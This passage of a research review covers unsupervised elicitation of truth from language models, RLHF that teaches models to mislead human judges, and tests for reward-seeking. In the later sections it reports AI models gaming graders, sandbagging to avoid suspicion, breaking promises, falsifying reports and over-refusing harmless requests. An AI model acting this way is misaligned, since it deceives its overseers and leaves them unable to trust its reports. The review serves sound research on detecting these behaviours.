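CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' corrected answers and that probe. CCS also transferred well. When trained only on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8% across the datasets.

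#### Other features that pass the check

Swapping the two probabilities in the example, so that p⁺ is 0.2 and p⁻ is 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss can't be used to tell the truth from its exact opposite. Burns, Ye and colleagues chose whichever of the two readings gave the higher accuracy, which makes limited use of the correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others.

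Ten questions give 20 statements, which can be marked true or false in about a million ways. The negation rule excludes 99.9% of these, but 1,024 remain and only one is entirely correct, so the rule alone can't identify the right answers. This fits Uesato's side of the argument over whether coherence can guarantee correct answers.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might not find them, and a simple probe can't represent every property. The researchers therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In many training runs, the probe had learned to detect the last word perfectly.

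A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another test, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and correct answers for everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

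The consistency rule may not contribute much even when CCS works. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, without using the consistency rule. Applied to the differences between paired activations, it scored 70.1% in the original tests, and Farquhar and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with those of CCS more than chance would explain. Both methods seem to find the most salient feature, so they would find truth only when no other feature is more salient.

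The researchers expected stricter consistency rules to have the same weakness. Representing what various people believe helps a model predict human writing, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Labelling a whole dataset

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tuned models on coherent answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a set of claims as true or false, searches for the labels that fit together best, and tunes the model on those labels.

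The search scores a labelled dataset D in two ways. Mutual predictability measures how easily the model can guess each label from all the others:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt and read off the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises.

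One such pattern is to call everything true, so the score also includes a penalty. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, for instance when two different answers to one maths problem are both marked correct. The overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability. The researchers started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

#### An example with four claims

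Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with these claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and claims 3 and 4 can't both be true either. The table scores four of the sixteen possible labellings. The probabilities are invented and, for simplicity, the same for every label in a row. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

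| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) if α = 1 | U(D) if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

The second row is the opposite of the first and just as consistent, so the CCS loss could not distinguish them. ICM can distinguish them because the model learned what "harmless" means in pretraining and assigns a higher probability to the first row.

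The last row shows a weakness. The sensible labelling scores highest when α = 1, but calling everything true scores highest when α = 50, because the penalty for contradictions is then relatively small. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

#### The search

Trying every labelling is impossible for a dataset of thousands, so ICM builds one up step by step:

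1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically linked to labelled ones, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the pair and choose the one with the highest U(D).
4. Keep the result if U(D) has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), then return to step 2.

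The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 falls from 61% to 2%. Accepting some of these changes lets the search move away from bad early labels. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled.

Suppose the search has marked claims 2 and 4 true and now picks claim 3. The model copies the pattern and marks claim 3 true as well, which contradicts claim 4. The search can resolve this by marking one of the two claims true and the other false. Marking claim 3 false fits better with the label on claim 2, so the search chooses that.

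### Coherent labels against correct ones

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with correct labels on four tasks. For TruthfulQA, the model judges whether a proposed answer is true, on questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. For GSM8K, it judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. For Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the last task, it picks which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man.

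The table shows the test accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples for the first three tasks. The GSM8K model has 8 billion parameters, and the others have 70 billion.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
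| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, coherence tuning came within 1.1 points of correctness tuning, much less than the seven-point gap in the hypothetical 2021 result. With 1,000 test questions for TruthfulQA, the 95% interval for the gap is about −1.4 to 3.6 points if the samples are treated as separate, so coherence tuning may still be modestly worse. Almost every remaining error is coherent but wrong, since a plain "true" or "false" always has the right form.

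Alpaca has no objectively correct labels. Its test labels are the majority vote of four people, while in the human-labelled training data only one person chose between the responses in each pair. ICM's lead on Alpaca shows that training on the model's own labels can work better than training on noisy human labels.

The gender task comes closest to the situation Christiano had in mind, because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test posts, while the model scored about 80% with either ICM labels or correct labels. The researchers could still score the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

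The researchers also compared ICM labels with correct labels to which they had added the same number of random errors, and the ICM labels worked better. They suggested that ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task better than random errors do. If so, the mistakes probably follow a pattern that consistency checks would miss.

#### Larger models and a chat assistant

On TruthfulQA, training with ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and about as well for the 70-billion-parameter one. Taken alone, this result suggests that the gap shrinks as models get larger, which would be the most encouraging pattern.

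The results for reward models point the other way. Wen and colleagues had two of Anthropic's base models label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained reward models on the labels. ICM labels did slightly better than high-quality human labels with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels did better on average with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels still learned a good deal, averaging 79%. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

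The researchers then used each Sonnet reward model to train a chat assistant by RL. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, perhaps because human labels are more reliable where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary, reported that a Haiku assistant trained with ICM beat its human-supervised counterpart. In both cases another reward model scored the assistants, so the scores measure that model's approval.

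#### Poems about the sun

ICM can only find a concept the model already connects with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and asked which was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. Training on correct labels would easily teach the model this preference.

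This failure is easy to accept because no reasonable person could guess the preference either. It is less clear what happens when the model has a strong but wrong prior about the task.

### How much the search adds

Much simpler methods do nearly as well on these datasets. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested the parts of ICM separately.

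The first step was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correct ones. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example scored within a point of correct examples. The model can evidently tell from the examples what sort of task it faces, even when their labels are random.

The researchers then added bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats. When they also repaired contradictions after each round, the method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% with tuning. ICM's compute-heavy search for mutually predictable labels may therefore add little, although bootstrapping also indirectly favours such labels.

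ICM matched training on correct labels only when the training set was small. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten more points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. The researchers think the larger sets taught the model new things, so ICM may have matched correct labels only at a level limited by the small training sets.

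Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original comparison:

- The consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels to decide which answers must agree. If the model recognises one answer in a group as false, the rule can force it to mark the others false too. ICM's 90.9% is probably too high as a result.
- The original prompts ended with a stray space, which made the base model expect a number. This may have lowered the floor.
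- On the gender task, a prompt without examples scored about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original study. Correct examples raised this only to about 78%, so most of the model's advantage over people was available without ICM.

The group could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Other researchers told the group they had similar trouble, although one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

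The bootstrapping results make ICM's reliability less important, because a method that needs less compute reaches similar accuracy. But both methods used favourable data. The examples were about half true and half false, every one had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient than the truth.

### Removing the favourable conditions

In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that each lack one of these conditions. They tested prompts, CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which they used in place of ICM because ICM takes more compute. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on correct answers to a very simple task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

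None of these methods tunes the language model, so the study doesn't test coherence tuning directly. But ICM and bootstrapping tune a model on the labels they produce, and a model tuned on bad labels would probably learn the mistakes in them.

#### A feature more salient than the truth

In the first test, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers then added a distraction to one solution at random and measured how far accuracy fell:

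| Distraction | Fall in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | More than 10 points |
| The solution has extra punctuation | Up to 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Up to 2 points |

A professor's opinion is probably the most salient of these to the model, and it did the most damage. It is also the most likely to occur in real data, where experts often agree on something false.

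A similar problem appeared with LIAR, a natural dataset of political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Every method correctly picked out political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was true, the answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy for every method except some combinations of PCA probes.

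The same happened with comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. A clear question is therefore not enough to make these methods identify the right concept.

#### Unbalanced data

A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and can't rebalance them without labels. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance using sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set and measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

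When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. At 0.75, an average malicious sequence would look less suspicious than 250 of every 1,000 safe ones, so the method would be far too weak to serve as a useful alarm.

The easy-to-hard probe was trained on the number task, so the imbalance couldn't affect it, and it scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. Training on correct labels, even from a trivial task, was the best protection against the imbalance here, provided the model was large enough.

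Some methods were already weak with balanced data. The team's later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attributes this weakness partly to salient features such as text length.

On the maths problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as the researchers expected. If every solution is correct, every text ending in "true" is right and every text ending in "false" is wrong, so subtracting the average for each ending should also remove the difference between right and wrong. The same argument applies when every solution is incorrect, but both methods then did at least as well as with balanced data. The researchers found this surprising and didn't explain it.

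#### Questions without an answer

The last challenge mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues defined the relative confidence on maths as

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

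where G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on political opinions, and μ for the average of each. The result approaches 1 if the opinions all receive the same middling score and is 0.5 if the two sets of scores look identical.

Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was almost as confident about matters of opinion as about arithmetic. All of these methods had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the averages are equal, 0.6 means that the scores for opinions are 82% as spread out as those for maths.

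The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The bootstrapped labels were consistent and easy to predict from one another, so the procedure could not detect that the questions had no correct answers.

#### Ensembles and mixed methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help, since the truth may be among the next few most salient features even if it isn't the first. They took a weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or the leading PCA directions. One version took a majority vote and reversed the probes that disagreed with it. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number task. The team also trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, which is close to Christiano's combination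 of correct source answers with coherence checks on the target.

These methods sometimes improved the results, but none was reliable. Only the PCA ensembles avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR, and they still tracked toxicity in the news comments. An earlier remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and then subtracts each group's average, didn't noticeably help with the professor's opinion.

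The mixed method's partial failure is only weak evidence against Christiano's combination, because the source task was extremely narrow and the coherence check used only the negation rule. Richer source tasks and stricter checks might do better. Canavan and colleagues also left out weak-to-strong methods and step-by-step reasoning.

Developers may not notice when these methods fail. They would use the methods where nobody has correct answers, so they could judge success only by coherence, and the liberal-leaning labels were highly coherent.

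### Coherence as a short description

A theory that first appeared in January 2026 tries to explain why training for coherence can improve accuracy at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The coherence χ of a set of answers is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Its negative, −χ, is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions. Coherent answers need few bits because each one helps to predict the next.

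The theory treats several methods as ways of searching for such answers. A debate in which each side keeps revising its argument in response to the other is an exact case. Bootstrapping is an approximation, and ICM differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) instead defines the improved model as the one closest to the original that satisfies a chosen set of coherence conditions.

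In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. There is a 30% chance that they put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise they put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with a 17.5% chance of each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, at 1.7 bits compared with 2.5 for any other.

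The example also shows that the most coherent set of answers may not be the most accurate, even when the model's probabilities are perfect. Mayonnaise on both has the best chance of being entirely right. But mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a 35% chance of being right, so answering the two questions separately gets more answers right on average (35% compared with 30%).

#### What the proof assumes

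The link to accuracy comes from a standard argument about overfitting. Suppose the correct answers to N of the questions are known. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on those N by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

For a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe and δ = 0.05, this margin is 10 points when N = 10,000 and 32 points when N = 1,000. A shorter description makes the margin smaller, so coherence acts as regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that might fit the known answers by luck.

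The formula assumes that the N questions are a random sample of all the questions, but source questions usually differ in kind from target questions. Correct answers about grammar, for example, are not a random sample of answers about both grammar and tone. The formula also assumes that some correct answers are available. ICM uses none, so N is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining supplies the missing supervision, because the base model has already learned from a huge amount of mostly accurate text. They conjecture that under certain conditions, maximising coherence alone is equivalent to fitting known answers with a coherence penalty, but offer only a heuristic argument. They do prove that measuring coherence with the model closest to the process that generated the true answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case. They note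 that this doesn't show that coherence works better in practice than other kinds of regularisation, which they haven't tested.

#### The theory and the failures

The theory predicts that coherence can lead to false answers. Coherence helps only if the true answers have a shorter description than the average set of answers the model would produce. The poems about the sun don't meet this condition, because the model has no basis for predicting labels that depend on the word "sun".

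The political statements in LIAR show why this condition is not sufficient. Suppose the true labels take 40 bits to describe, an average set takes 60, and labels that follow political leaning take 25. The true labels have a much shorter description than average, but a search for the most coherent labels will still choose the ones that follow political leaning. The search is guaranteed to find the true labels only if their description is shorter than that of every other set. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes most coherent but false systems unlikely, and accept that it may not single out the right one.

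Unbalanced data is a problem because the theory measures success by the share of correct answers. If 99% of command sequences are safe, labelling them all safe is highly coherent and 99% accurate but catches no malware. The theory also assumes that every question has one correct answer, so on political opinions, coherence optimisation will choose an answer even where none is correct, unless "can't tell" is an option and is predictable to the model.

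In the team's experiments, accuracy fell when optimisation went too far. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average of 45.9% in each run's best round, then fell to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The method still helped, but about half of the peak improvement was lost, and an experimenter without the correct answers can't tell which round was best.

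In another experiment, which the researchers describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific and four emotional questions. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones. When asked about photosynthesis, the model eventually offered "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike in tone, which is unrelated to whether they were true.

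In the most promising experiment, researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to groups of related maths problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. The deceptive solutions looked more likely than the honest ones when judged one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. This supports Christiano's view that it is hard to keep a falsehood consistent across many related questions, even when the checker is far weaker than the model it checks.

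Qiu and colleagues go further and suggest that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment can't establish that, because GPT-5 was only prompted to be convincing and was never trained against this check.

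## Training for approval or reward and testing for correctness

Coherence tuning rewards answers for fitting together. Developers more often tune models on a grader's verdicts. The grader can be a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests. Its verdicts usually carry some direct information about the truth, since even a mediocre grader passes more right answers than wrong ones. But RL makes every approved answer more likely, including those approved by mistake, so the model also learns which wrong answers pass.

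A grader that passes correct answers more often than any kind of wrong answer can still train a model to give wrong answers. Suppose the French experiment includes some ironic sentences, and the grader passes 90% of correct answers about their tone, 80% of wrong answers that confidently describe the literal mood, and 30% of other wrong answers. A model that tries to detect the irony and succeeds on 40% of the sentences will pass 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. A model that always confidently describes the literal mood will pass 80% of the time despite always being wrong, so training favours it. Trying to detect the irony would earn more reward only if the model succeeded on over 83% of the sentences.

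The two objectives overlap when a grader judges coherence, as in Christiano's plausibility training. A person judging whether an answer "seems coherent" might well favour long or confident answers, whereas a fixed rule, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true, does not.

### Convincing human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each model answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage, then compared the verdicts with the correct answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems.

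A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the model had improved. If half of the answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in the approval rate for wrong answers adds 12 points to the overall approval rate, even though the model gives no more correct answers.

The models were much weaker than today's and the judges were rushed, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Training for approval can also improve accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, RL on chat with a reward model also improved coding.

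Most recent examples of models exploiting their graders involve automated graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases support the idea that models learn to exploit the grader instead of doing the task. They don't measure how often people accept wrong answers, so they are little help in estimating how large the 2024 effect would be now.

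### Four ways to train on preferences

Developers can use the same human preferences in several ways, and the choice affects how the model behaves on unfamiliar data. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual RL method. It trains a reward model on the preferences, then tunes the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
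- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the probability of the preferred response and that of the rejected one.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is similar but doesn't need pairs. A label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each response is enough.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) imitates the preferred responses and, at the same time, raises their odds relative to the rejected ones.

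The researchers started each algorithm from the same supervised version of LLaMA-7B and used the same mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. They also tested a method called best-of-16, in which the supervised model writes sixteen responses and PPO's reward model picks one. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests:

| Method | Familiar dataset | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
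|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

On the familiar dataset, the model trained with KTO looked slightly safer than the one trained with PPO. On DataAdvisor, the KTO model complied with about a third of the harmful requests, and the PPO model with one in fifty. A developer who tested only on familiar requests would have missed this difference.

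The supervised model is a poor baseline because its training data contained no safety examples. Its 91.3% reflects that omission and isn't evidence that supervised tuning transfers badly. Best-of-16 is more informative. It filtered the supervised model's responses using the same reward model that trained the much safer PPO version. This more than halved harmful compliance on familiar requests but reduced it much less on unfamiliar ones. A reward model can be good enough for training and still be a weak filter when the model being filtered rarely produces a safe response.

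DPO and KTO did best on factuality. With fairly random sampling, DPO's factuality score was 10.3 points lower on an unfamiliar set of 805 instructions than on familiar ones, while PPO's was 18.8 points lower. With less random sampling, KTO had the smallest drop, at 12.5 points. PPO did better on conciseness. Its score fell by 6 points on the unfamiliar set, compared with 17.5 for DPO. DPO tended to write long responses, which made ordinary answers wordy but helped when it refused a harmful request, because it often suggested a safe alternative.

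The safety results are the most reliable. Janiak and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of verdicts about harmful compliance, 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. The last figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The annotators checked the judge on responses from four models other than the tuned ones, so its error rates may differ for the tuned models.

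"Factuality" in this study is itself a measure of the judge's approval. For instructions, it is the share of responses that the judge rated at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. A model could score better by writing detailed answers that the judge is unlikely to fault. DPO's lead in factuality might therefore be connected to its long responses, and a test with short answers and a fixed answer key would show whether it is.

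When the researchers let PPO move the model further from its starting point, the model refused many more harmless requests. A reward model that has learned to score refusals highly can cause this behaviour, and a test containing only harmful requests would rate such a model as perfectly safe.

### Telling two motives apart

A model that scores high on any of these tests may be trying to do what its users or developers want, or it may be trying to do whatever the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Like Christiano's instrumental policy, reward-seeking becomes apparent only where the grader's rewards differ from what the developers want.

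*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a conflict between following the user's request and seeking reward. A user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

Placing such a clue in the prompt is an unreliable test because capable models often recognise the test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. In their tests, two checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

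Before the test, the researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, in which an invented fact was true, and tuned the model to predict them, a method called synthetic document finetuning. Afterwards the model tends to act as if the fact were true, and the researchers call this tendency a belief.

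#### Two opposite beliefs

The main experiments used harmless choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. Both give the same result. The procedure was as follows:

1. Tune one copy of the model on documents according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
2. Tune another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
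3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

The two motives now predict opposite results:

| What guides the model | First copy | Second copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's rewards | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| The leadership's wishes | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Its own coding habits | No change | No change | Near zero |

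An earlier design, which taught the model about only one party at a time, failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then tuned it on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model might satisfy the grader because it infers that users want the same thing. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

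The researchers repeated the test with two other coding choices and with all six pairings of grader, users, leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, since it has no special role in the model's training. They usually reported the difference in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)] for a rate p, because percentages have a ceiling. A habit that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by at most five percentage points, however strongly the model follows the grader.

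To validate the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that the training hadn't fully worked, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The trained version had still moved towards users compared with the original, so a change in the measurement seems easier to interpret than a single value.

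Models that cheat on tests would be expected to lean towards the grader too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to cheat on tests. For comprehensions, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the difference was 2 points in the ordinary version and only 15 in the cheating version, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

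#### Four stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, all from a long RL run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They tuned 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader over users, the leadership and EU law. Results for pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less across checkpoints. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every pair.

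The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks. It was smaller on the other two, and for some pairings uncertain or slightly negative.

The team also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences.

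| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause that dishonesty. Documents saying the grader rewarded finishing changed little, while documents saying it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise nearly every time. An evaluator who saw only the 9% could easily mistake this for a commitment to honesty. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

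### What the measurement leaves open

The test can't show why a model cares about the grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being modified so that it can pursue another aim later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a range of related motives and argues that some are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task. A model with one of these motives could produce the same positive difference but behave quite differently when nobody is grading it.

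The results also come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, where RL pressure is strong and signs of grading are easy to spot. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to the type of task, so a model might look for a grader when it writes code but not when it discusses French literature. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3.

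A result near zero may mean only that the model didn't recall the grader's preference and so couldn't act on it. On some tasks the tuned models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents. Small differences in how the documents portray each party could also affect the result. The researchers matched the documents for length, variety and tone but couldn't rule out every such difference.

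The test shows how behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't measure accuracy on target tasks, which is its largest omission for the question of transfer. A reward-seeking model might answer questions about tone very well if it assumes that a strict bilingual grader is checking, but it might do badly if it assumes that the grader has only a dictionary or that there is no grader. An experimenter could test this directly by teaching one copy of the model that graders are strict and another that they are lenient, then comparing their accuracy on tone. The design would need a further control, because the documents used to teach these beliefs might also change what the model thinks users want.

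In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said the method might also measure sycophancy or secret loyalties, though the team had barely explored this. A commenter asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses such measurements as a training reward, so models have had no incentive to discount what they learn from documents. If developers started training against the measurement, a low score would be much weaker evidence that a model does not seek reward.

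### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks. If a model always reports the literal mood of a sentence, adding ironic sentences to its training should help. This may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

Training on a variety of environments (the tasks and graders used in RL) might even make reward-seeking more likely, because it can earn reward in many of them, whereas a narrower trick may work in only one. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes this hypothesis based on a toy mathematical model.

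Testing such ideas requires a way to measure what RL selects for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL.

#### How a behaviour spreads

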